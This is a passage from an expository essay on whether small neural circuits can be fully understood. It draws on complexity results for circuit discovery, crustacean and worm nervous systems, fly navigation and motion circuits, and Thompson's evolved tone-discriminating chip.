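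So the results about programs don't apply to any circuit of fixed size. If each neuron has finitely many levels, the network has finitely many states. With no noise and a constant input, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Following it until it repeats answers every question about what it will do. Even Antihydra becomes easy to settle, because its number grows by half in each round, and a network with room for a hundred binary digits would run out of space after about 165 rounds. A laptop can run that many in a tiny fraction of a second.

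### A cycle longer than the age of the universe

A question about a finite network can be decidable and still take far too long to answer by watching what the network does. If a network of a hundred on-off neurons goes through all 2¹⁰⁰ of its states (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) before it repeats, a computer simulating a billion steps a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to follow it, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

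But a network can run for that long and still be easy to understand. Consider a binary counter with a hundred digits, each stored in an on-off neuron. At each tick, a digit flips if all the digits below it are on. (This takes a few extra neurons per digit, because flipping depends on an "either but not both" rule, which Bates notes is beyond a single neuron.) The counter goes through all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations before it starts again. Nobody will ever see it finish, but a child could learn how it works. It is also easy to predict, because if it starts at zero, its state after t ticks is t written in binary. Finding its state after a trillion trillion ticks only requires converting one number.

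*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs* (2018) found that LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, learn to use a counting mechanism.

Other networks of this size may have no such shortcut. A network could scramble its hundred digits at every tick, much as a cipher does, and running it might be the quickest way to find its state many ticks later. The person who designed the scrambling would still know exactly how it works. Someone who found the network without its design might never work it out, but the length of its cycle wouldn't be the reason.

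### Networks with random weights

A better argument that small networks can be incomprehensible only requires counting. A fully connected network of a hundred neurons has 10,000 parameters. If each is an 8-bit number, it takes 80,000 bits to write them all down, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks.

Descriptions of networks in any given language, including English with equations, can be encoded in bits. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ descriptions that are more than k bits shorter than the full list of parameters. Each describes at most one network, so fewer than one network in 2ᵏ has a description that short. When k is 20, that is fewer than one in a million, and 20 bits is only two or three letters of text. So almost no network with random weights has a description much shorter than its list of weights.

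This rules out a compact account of the exact weights, but an explanation doesn't need to reproduce them exactly, because some of the information is irrelevant to what the network does. Renumbering the neurons, for example, changes the list of weights without changing the behaviour. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to number a hundred neurons, so ignoring the numbering removes only about 525 of the 80,000 bits. The description can be much shorter when the behaviour is simple. If the connections are weak enough, all activity dies away whatever the exact weights are, and saying so leaves out nothing important.

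A fact about nearly all possible networks might not be true of trained or evolved ones. Training usually starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve performance on a task, while evolution keeps the animals whose circuits work well enough. Both processes select networks that do something useful, which are a tiny minority of all possible networks.

Some trained networks are known to have short descriptions. The training program, its data and its random seed are enough to reproduce the final weights on the same hardware. In a small experiment where a simple rule generates the data, together these might take up far fewer than 80,000 bits. But describing how to produce a network doesn't explain how it works, as Lillicrap and Kording's example of a program under 100 lines long showed.

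Being good at a task doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism either. A network that has memorised a thousand random yes-or-no answers must contain about a thousand bits that no explanation can compress. Some of the network's initial randomness may also survive training and get mixed up with the parts that matter. Researchers have not yet been able to explain one trained network with only 16 neurons. So the counting argument shows that there are enormous numbers of incomprehensible networks, but it is little help in judging whether a circuit that performs a task is one of them.

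### The difficulty of checking every input

Complexity theory is more relevant to finite networks than computability theory. It studies how quickly the work needed to solve a type of problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof that the answer is yes can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would make every problem in NP tractable. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

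Verifying that a network with on-off inputs never turns its output on is NP-hard, even if the network has no feedback and every weight is known, because neurons can act as logic gates. Using a function that turns negative totals into zero, Bates builds AND from x₁ + x₂ − 1 and NOT from 1 − x. These gates can turn any logical formula into a network of similar size whose output turns on exactly when the formula is true. Verifying that the output never turns on then means showing that no combination of inputs makes the formula true. Determining whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the classic NP-hard problem.

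### Finding the neurons that matter

Many researchers try to understand a trained network by finding a small subset of its neurons that accounts for some behaviour. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) call a subset of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the full network after the other neurons are removed. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a network without feedback is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to match the full network on a single input.

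One of Adolfi and colleagues' proofs starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. They turn the group into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons if and only if the group includes k such people. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also solve this problem quickly.

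Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this to many other questions that researchers ask about networks. Some of the results are:

| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a certain size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
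| Is there a small set whose activity, copied from a run on another input, also brings over that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small | coNP-hard, but manageable if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
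| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Tractable | Open |
| What is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable | Open |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" answer is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be even harder, because they involve a search inside a search. Finding a circuit that works for every input means searching for a circuit and, for each candidate, searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on test examples sometimes turn out to be wrong on other inputs.

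Limiting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest, under any of the five definitions of approximation tried.

The circuit problem becomes tractable if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest possible. One way to solve this version is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one removed. The remaining neurons form a sufficient circuit, which needs that last neuron but may include many others it doesn't need. With a hundred neurons, this takes at most a hundred trials. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which discards one component at a time, finds circuits of this kind. They think this helps explain why its results vary and often include unnecessary parts.

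### What worst-case hardness means for a hundred neurons

NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as networks get larger. It doesn't determine how difficult any particular network is, and a problem can be NP-hard even if it is easy for every network of a hundred neurons. In the puzzle about acquaintances, for instance, a hundred neurons can represent 20 people and 78 pairs who know each other. There are only 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20, so a computer can check them all in an instant. The network would have to be much larger to make this puzzle hard for a computer.

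Other networks of a hundred neurons may be harder than that one, but researchers can search them directly if the circuit is small. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten neurons out of a hundred. At a billion trials a second, testing them all on one input would take about five hours. For circuits of twenty neurons it would take about 17,000 years, so researchers would need a better method. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often do reasonably well in practice, although no known method is fast in every case.

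Adolfi and colleagues are more pessimistic about trained networks in general. They used worst-case analysis because little is known about which interpretability problems are easy. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these searches easier, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. If they are right, the difficulty of these searches would be a serious obstacle to finding circuits automatically in large models. It matters less in a circuit of a hundred neurons, where researchers can run many of the searches in full or study each neuron individually.

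Finding a circuit is also only part of understanding it. In the alternating pair, the smallest sufficient circuit is both neurons, and knowing that doesn't explain the rhythm.

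## Living nervous systems with few cells

Morozova and colleagues took the neurons for their alternating pairs from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 or 27 neurons (about 30 in lobsters) that moves the stomach. Biologists have studied it since the late 1960s. Its cells are large, and an expert can recognise each one in every animal by the muscle it controls. The ganglion produces nearly the same rhythms in a dish as in the animal. These advantages should make it at least as easy to fully understand as any other living circuit of its size.

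### The pyloric rhythm

The ganglion produces two rhythms. One moves the teeth inside the stomach and runs intermittently. The other, the pyloric rhythm, drives the filtering of chewed food and runs continuously, at between one cycle every five seconds and two cycles a second. Three kinds of neuron fire in sequence in each cycle: PD (pyloric dilator), then LP (lateral pyloric), then PY (pyloric).

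1. A neuron called AB sets the pace. Its own membrane currents make its voltage rise and fall, with no rhythmic input from anywhere else. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections, tie it to the two PD neurons, so all three fire together.
2. While they fire, AB and PD inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent.
3. When the burst ends, the inhibition wears off. LP and PY both rebound, because being held down has primed currents that now push their voltage up. LP rebounds faster, so it fires first, and it inhibits PY.
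4. PY recovers more slowly. Once it starts firing it inhibits LP and ends LP's burst.
5. By then AB's voltage is climbing again. AB and PD fire, silence the others, and the cycle restarts.

The order of firing depends on how quickly each neuron rebounds from inhibition, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. The pacemaker inhibits both LP and PY, and they inhibit each other, so they look almost interchangeable in the diagram. LP fires first because it rebounds faster. If PY rebounded faster, the order could reverse without any change to the connections.

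### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The speed of the rebound depends on how many ion channels of each kind a neuron has. Each neuron in the computer model from *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* has nine kinds of current. The model's rhythm withstands changes in synaptic strength better than changes in the neurons' own currents.

Chemical modulators also change how neurons and synapses behave, sometimes for minutes or longer. Nerve endings in the ganglion release more than fifteen of them, and others arrive in the blood. AB can't drive the rhythm without at least one. In the spiny lobster, dopamine excites AB and suppresses the PD neurons. The inhibition AB produces starts and ends faster than PD's, so this changes the timing of the whole cycle. Some modulators cause a neuron to switch from the pyloric rhythm to the chewing rhythm.

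The cause of such a switch can be hard to trace. One five-neuron model has a fast pair, a slow pair and a middle neuron that can follow either. Weakening the electrical connections, the synapses onto the middle neuron, or the inhibition within the two pairs can make that neuron switch from following one pair to following the other.

The same neuron can also differ in shape between animals. Otopalik, Goeritz and colleagues traced the branches of identified neurons in several crabs (*Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion*, 2017). The branches of one neuron totalled about 10 millimetres in one crab and 49 in another. Slow voltage changes spread through these branches with little loss, though, so the circuit may not need them to have any particular shape. If so, a complete explanation of the rhythm can leave out their shape.

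### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested how far the other details could vary. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, with AB and PD merged into one, and seven inhibitory synapses. For each neuron they chose five or six versions with different channel densities, and for each synapse five or six strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits. About 20 per cent fired in the pyloric order, and 452,516, or 2.2 per cent of the total, also matched the timing in recordings from real lobsters.

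Circuits with nearly identical rhythms could have very different synapses and channels. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* supports this with a later set of model circuits, which all fire in the same order even though seven of their 15 parameters range over more than 94 per cent of the allowed values.

Many different circuits can produce the same rhythm, so a recording of the rhythm isn't enough to identify the circuit that produced it. Averaging measurements from several animals doesn't help much either, because a circuit with the average values may not work even if each animal's circuit does. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed this problem with averaging in single model neurons in 2002.

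Working over a wide range of settings doesn't by itself make a circuit harder to understand. The two alternating neurons also work over a wide range, and two inequalities describe all of it. Prinz and colleagues knew every parameter of every circuit they simulated, but they didn't have a similarly short rule for telling which 2.2 per cent would work.

Researchers have since found other ways of describing that set. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a version of the circuit with 31 parameters, and trains an artificial neural network to estimate which combinations could have produced a given recording. This method can find a path from one working circuit to a very different one along which the rhythm barely changes. The resulting description is useful, but it is itself a trained network with many weights, which makes it more like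 a lookup table than like the two inequalities.

### Selverston's question

In 1980 Allen Selverston, who had worked out much of the lobster ganglion's wiring, published an article called *Are central pattern generators understandable?* A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces rhythmic movements without needing rhythmic input. Selverston thought the techniques of the time were unlikely ever to give a complete understanding of any but the simplest of these circuits, mainly because nobody could find and characterise all of the neurons involved. He also complained that the field had little theory, and that explanations made up to fit the data usually turned out to be wrong. He proposed characterising every neuron, mapping every synapse, and then analysing how they interact.

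Biologists have identified all the neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion, the synapses between them, and the transmitters they use. Eve Marder, whose laboratory has studied the ganglion for decades, said on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 130 Eve Marder*) that a wiring diagram is "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient". It limits what a circuit can do and makes some outputs much more likely than others. For instance, two neurons that inhibit each other will probably alternate, but sometimes they fire together. When the interviewer suggested that the range of possible outputs was vast, Marder replied that the ganglion can produce many patterns but that they are "all explicable". She was much less hopeful about inferring a circuit from the rhythm it produces.

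She now worries most about hidden variation. Past experience can change a ganglion in ways that don't show in its normal rhythm and appear only under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the same point, which the escape and release circuits illustrated with only two neurons.

Selverston's question now has a fairly good answer. People can name the pyloric circuit's function, explain its firing order in a few steps, and deliberately change its rhythm with drugs or injected currents. They can't predict how a particular crab's ganglion will respond to a new kind of stress, mostly because nobody can measure all the channels in one animal. Anyone who had those measurements could put them into a simulation but would still lack a short rule for which settings work, which is a problem of comprehension rather than measurement.

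### The worm's connectome

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long whose usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. Biologists in Cambridge published a nearly complete wiring diagram of these neurons in 1986, after 15 years of slicing worms and tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope pictures. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), this diagram, the first connectome, combined data from several animals and had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions.

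The worm's wiring diagram was useful almost at once. The biologist Martin Chalfie wanted to know why a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. He used the diagram to predict which neurons carried each response, then confirmed his predictions by destroying those neurons with a laser, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. By 2013, such experiments had found a role in behaviour for more than 60 per cent of the worm's types of neuron.

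People had much less success in predicting which connections matter. The touch-sensing neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 types of neuron, but the only type essential for the escape receives just four of them. In the head, the key connection accounts for two synapses out of 58. Choosing the connections with the most synapses would have been wrong both times. The diagram also didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Some of the wiring is ambiguous even with that information. The chemical synapses of one type of sensory neuron make the worm avoid a certain scent, while its gap junctions help draw worms together, which is nearly the opposite response.

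The neuroscientist Anthony Movshon argued in a public debate that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, told Scientific American that her laboratory looks at its wiring diagrams for every experiment and uses them to come up with hypotheses. These claims are compatible because a connectome is strong evidence about which explanations are possible but much weaker evidence about which one is true.

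### Signals that bypass the wiring

In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested predictions based on the connectome. They used flashes of light to activate a chosen neuron in a worm while a microscope recorded activity across the head, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from the predictions. Some neurons responded even though they had no direct connection to the activated one.

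Part of the explanation is neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release into the surrounding fluid. They can affect any cell with the right receptor, even if no synapse joins the two. In mutant worms that couldn't release them normally, some of the unexplained signals disappeared. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, though biologists had thought of neuropeptides as slow. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

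The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some peptides act on several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. In effect, the worm has a second network that electron microscopes can't detect, so the 1986 diagram left out many of the connections.

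A small nervous system can be much easier to understand when its chemistry is simpler, as in the larva of *Platynereis*, a marine worm. The larva steers by beating tiny hairs called cilia, and the system that links its eyes to the cilia has only 71 cells. Chew and colleagues (2017), in *Connectomics*, describe how Csaba Verasztó and colleagues mapped the neurons that control the cilia and identified their transmitters. Neurons that release acetylcholine stop all the cilia, neurons that release serotonin speed them up, and the two groups are active at different times. Biologists had already identified all the neuropeptides found in this worm. One sentence about the two groups of neurons can explain how the cilia stop and start, but the work falls well short of explaining every cell.

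### Simulated worms

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to behaviour. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals ran only from the simulated neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback, and the team had to guess many properties of the channels from other species. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, praise the project but think a lack of data limited it from the start.

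In BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, simulated neurons control a body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses in its simulated environment affects the neurons in turn. The simulated worm swims towards food in a realistic zigzag. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each with up to 14 types of ion channel, and the team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings of real cells. They set the strengths of the connections by computer search, looking for values that reproduced the patterns of activity seen in living worms.

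That last step limits what the model can show about the real mechanism. Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of circuits of only three neurons that fit a lobster's rhythm. This model has 136 neurons, so it could produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism in far more ways. It also lacks neuropeptides, which no simulation of the worm had included by 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers are still working to join the parts of the problem. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025), for example, uses such a model to look for the pathways from sensation to movement.

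Other researchers try to predict the worm's neural activity without working out the detailed mechanisms. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead at best. If the error keeps shrinking with more data as it did in the study, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even if that worked, it would meet only the weakest test of understanding, and people would have to explain the artificial network as well as the worm's.

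### How many experiments a causal account would take

To find out how neurons affect one another, researchers have to stimulate them and see what happens, not just watch. If two neurons are active together, one may be driving the other or something else may be driving both. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording calls the problem of inferring influences from observed activity "generally ill-posed".

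Haspel, Kording and colleagues hope to work out the output of each neuron in the worm for any combination of inputs, and so to simulate the whole animal. The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, and they think one automated set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year. They suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that most worms would have one, two or three such neurons. A microscope would then record how the worms respond to flashes of light, with ten paralysed animals tested at a time. The plan leaves out learning and other slow changes.

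The figures are encouraging for single neurons, because each would respond to light in about 333 of the 50,000 worms. But any particular pair would respond together in only about two worms a year, so measuring how pairs interact would take many set-ups or many years. There are also about 4.5 million groups of three neurons, and 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, possible groups of any size.

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, proves that there may be no general way around this. Unless P = NP, no method can always answer questions such as which smallest set of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour without a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the connectome is known. This is the experimental counterpart of the results by Adolfi and colleagues, and it shares their weakness of describing the worst case. Ramaswamy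 replies that the hard circuits in his proof look rather simple. He also points out that most animals have more neurons than seconds to live, so researchers couldn't do even one experiment per neuron in the animal's lifetime. The worm is an exception because it lives for about 1.2 million seconds, which in principle would be enough for an experiment on every pair of its neurons.

*Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans* (2021) argues that experimenters who disturb the worm's nervous system only slightly need to consider at most two targets at a time. In a simple model of the worm's neural activity, a few pairs of "pivotal" neurons had a strong effect on how neurons fire together. But small disturbances reveal only how a system behaves close to its normal state, and the worm's nervous system may move far from that state when the worm switches from feeding to fleeing.

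The plan also relies on pooling results from thousands of worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. If the worms differ in the way that Prinz's model circuits do, a simulated worm built from their average might not work. Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the range of this variation and build many slightly different simulated worms.

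People understand some of the worm's reflexes well. They know what the touch circuit does and which neurons it needs, and they can remove either of its responses by killing the right cells. For the nervous system as a whole, they have good hypotheses and partial simulations of a few behaviours. Nearly all the obstacles so far have been in measurement. Nobody yet has a complete and correct model of the worm, so the worm is poor evidence on whether people could understand such a model.

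### The fly's compass

In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a mechanism for rats' sense of direction. Rats have neurons that each fire when the head points a particular way. Skaggs and colleagues imagined these neurons in a ring, in order of preferred direction. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the ones further away. Wherever activity starts, it gathers into a single bump, because two bumps would suppress each other until only one remained. If the ring is symmetrical, the bump can rest anywhere, so its position can store a direction even in the dark.

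To move the bump when the animal turns, they added two more groups of neurons. Both copy the activity in the ring and send it back, one group shifted a step clockwise and the other a step anticlockwise. When the animal turns, signals about the turn make one group more active, and that group moves the bump around the ring.

The best evidence for this mechanism came from flies twenty years later. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) recorded from neurons in the middle of a fruit fly's brain while the fly walked on a ball. About fifty neurons there send branches into a ring-shaped structure. A single bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. The bump persisted in the dark but gradually drifted off course. In 2017 two teams found the neurons that shift the bump. These neurons connect to the ring with an offset, clockwise from one side of the brain and anticlockwise from the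 other. When the fly turns, the neurons on one side become more active.

Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) then used light to create a new bump in a different part of the ring. The old bump disappeared, and the new one stayed after the light went off and moved as the fly turned. The theory predicts this for a circuit that allows only one bump and can hold it anywhere. The result would be hard to explain if the bump only reflected what the fly was seeing.

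Later connectomes of this part of the brain showed the offset connections in detail, along with the inhibitory neurons. The wiring diagram was much more informative here than for most of the worm, because researchers knew the circuit's function and what pattern to look for.

The theory assumed a large number of neurons. With only a few, the bump should tend to settle at certain favoured positions, like a wheel with flat spots. Marcella Noorman and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that even a very small ring can hold the bump at any angle if its connections have the right strengths. However, noise or small errors in those strengths do more harm in a small ring than in a large one. How a fly's brain sets and maintains the right strengths is still partly unexplained.

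People come close to fully understanding how the compass does its main job. They know its function, can explain its mechanism briefly, and have used that explanation to predict the result of an unusual intervention. They don't know why every cell and connection is there, but that would be a far more demanding test.

### The fly's motion detector

Flies also have a circuit that detects which way things are moving. Researchers had a mathematical theory of this computation long before they could find the neurons, and they still disagree about how those neurons perform it.

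A single light sensor can't tell left from right, because it receives the same flash whichever way a bright spot passes. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who had been studying how beetles turn to follow moving patterns, proposed comparing two neighbouring points, A and B. Delay the signal from A by a time τ and multiply it by the signal from B. If something moves from A to B at the right speed, the two signals arrive together and the product is large. Subtract the mirror image, with B delayed instead, and the result is positive for one direction and negative for the other:

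R = A(t − τ) · B(t) − A(t) · B(t − τ)

Suppose a pattern of smooth stripes moves past. Each point then sees its brightness rise and fall as a sine wave, and B lags behind A by an angle φ that depends on the width of the stripes. If the brightness changes at a rate ω (in radians per second), the average output is

sin φ · sin ωτ.

The formula predicts that the output is largest when ωτ is a quarter of a cycle, so the detector responds most strongly to a certain rate of flicker, not a certain speed. It also predicts that if the stripes are so narrow that φ is more than half a cycle, sin φ becomes negative and the detector signals the wrong direction. Experiments confirmed both of these odd predictions in insects, which turn the wrong way when the stripes are fine enough. Researchers could therefore predict behaviour from a one-line formula without knowing which cells carried out the computation.

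In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a rival theory, based on work in rabbits, that the eye detects direction by cancelling signals rather than multiplying them. Delayed inhibition comes from one side. When an object moves in the wrong direction, the inhibition arrives together with the excitation and blocks it, but when the object moves in the right direction, the inhibition arrives too late.

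In fruit flies, T4 cells are the first neurons to signal the direction of moving bright edges. Shin-ya Takemura and colleagues mapped these cells' inputs with an electron microscope in 2013. They reported that two types of input cell received signals from slightly different points in the fly's field of view, and suggested that these types were the two arms of the motion detector. They couldn't reproduce the difference with a more complete map in 2017. That map also included other inputs that could support either of two theories of motion detection.

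Electrical recordings seemed to favour inhibition. Eyal Gruntman, Sandro Romani and Michael Reiser (2018) measured the voltage inside T4 cells and found fast excitation with slower inhibition to one side, much as Barlow and Levick had proposed. A simple model that added up these inputs predicted the cells' responses to moving bars. In the matching cells for dark edges, Carl Wienecke and colleagues (2018) found that simple addition was enough to make the voltage respond more strongly to one direction. They suggested that part of the extra amplification others had reported arises later, when the voltage changes the cell's calcium level, which most imaging experiments measure.

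Lukas Groschner and colleagues (2022) revived the idea that T4 cells multiply their inputs. They recorded from T4 cells and from the cells that give them input. One of these input cells is active in the dark and holds open chloride channels in the T4 cell, which makes the T4 cell leaky. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches this input first and silences it. The channels close, and the excitation that arrives a moment later has more effect.

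Some invented numbers show why this resembles multiplication. Suppose the cell's ordinary leak is 1, the chloride channels add 3, and the excitation opens channels worth 1. The excitation then raises the voltage by 1/(1 + 3 + 1), or 20 per cent of the maximum. With the chloride channels closed, the same excitation raises the voltage by 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Closing the channels without excitation does nothing if they weren't already moving the voltage. In that case, the two events together raise the voltage by 50 per cent of the maximum, while their separate effects add up to only 20 per cent. When Groschner and colleagues reduced the amount of this chloride channel in T4 cells, the cells became less selective for direction and the flies' responses to motion changed.

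Both mechanisms may operate in the same cell, one boosting the response to motion one way and the other blocking the response to motion the other way. Researchers have not yet agreed on how much each contributes, and the answer may depend on the stimulus and on whether they measure voltage or calcium. Each proposed mechanism is easy enough to understand, and the main difficulty is measuring what happens in a cell with very thin branches.

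Knowing what a circuit does can help researchers predict how its neurons behave when the wiring diagram alone is not enough. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They knew that the circuit was for seeing motion but didn't know the properties of the individual neurons or synapses, so they trained those parameters until the network could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much like the real ones, in agreement with 26 earlier studies, and its T4 cells developed their preference for direction even though the model was not fitted to recordings of T4 cells.

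## Electronic circuits used as tests of understanding

The main obstacle to understanding living circuits was usually measurement. Electronic circuits and simulated networks are much easier to measure, because researchers can copy them exactly, cut and restore connections, and often read the state of every part. Researchers have tried to explain three very different systems: a circuit that artificial evolution produced on a chip, a microprocessor that engineers designed, and a network of 14 neurons that evolved to control a simulated creature.

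### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what electronic circuits would evolve without engineers' design rules. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that evolved to tell two tones apart.

The chip was a grid of small logic cells that a computer could rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. Each cell exchanged signals with its four neighbours and could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole arrangement.

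The input was a square wave, which alternates between high and low, at a frequency of either 1 or 10 kilohertz. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but the circuit had none, and many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit's cells react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, around 200,000 times longer.

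The selection procedure was simple:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score is the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of the current strings, favouring parents with high scores, and flip an average of 2.7 bits in each.
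4. Return to step 2.

The best of the original 50 strings put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because the scoring only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

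### What the logic diagram left out

Thompson next looked for cells that the circuit could do without. A program froze the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, and left a cell frozen if the circuit still worked just as well. This left 32 cells unfrozen.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output in the wiring diagram, so they shouldn't have affected it, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them. Freezing one of them ruined the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

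The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution, but its output began to flicker for one of the tones when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Loading the same bits into a different corner of the chip lowered the score by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. An ordinary digital circuit would have worked equally well in either corner.

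A logic diagram misses these effects because a logic cell is physically an amplifier made of transistors. Its output normally swings fully to high or low, and engineers follow design rules that give it time to do so before the signal can loop back to the cell's input. The circuit evolved without these rules, so the diagram showed which cells fed which but could not be used to predict what they would do.

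### How far the later analysis got

Science Frontiers (1998), a newsletter about scientific anomalies, reported that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked. But Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained most of how it worked.

They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, to see how much of the behaviour this explained. The resulting diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. A high input breaks all the loops in A and B, because it fixes the outputs of certain gates whatever their other inputs are, just as a single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate. Both parts therefore stop changing within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Part C is a loop that holds its last value and supplies the output.

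Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and that a single pulse is enough to change it. A pulse of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the faster tone, makes the output high, and a pulse of 500 microseconds makes it low. The output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So the circuit responds to the pulse's length, even though nothing appears to happen in the circuit during the pulse.

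They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse. When they routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time, they saw no activity in any of the loops. They also built a detector from two cells to detect signals too brief to see from outside, and found none.

Studying the circuit's ancestors helped explain how it works. In the earliest one that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on how long the pulse had been. Part A of the final circuit does something similar. When the input falls, A starts to oscillate, and its activity in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on whether the pulse was long or short. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output, which Thompson and Layzell reproduced in simulation.

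The analysis also largely explained the cells with no path to the output. These cells lie on or next to the routes that carry signals from A to B and C, and the delays along those routes are crucial. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

Thompson and Layzell never found out how part A retains a trace of the pulse's length. A simulation of the whole circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips, so the trace must depend on some property of the original chip. They ruled out hidden signals and slow heating. Their best guess was that stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

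This falls short of full understanding because the circuit's memory remains unexplained. Nobody had tested the circuit for long, and some circuits behave well for a long time and then abruptly change. Thompson and Layzell could still say that this was very unlikely here, because every high half of the wave resets the logic. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and Jon Bird also evolved a set of oscillators that later analysis often failed to explain.

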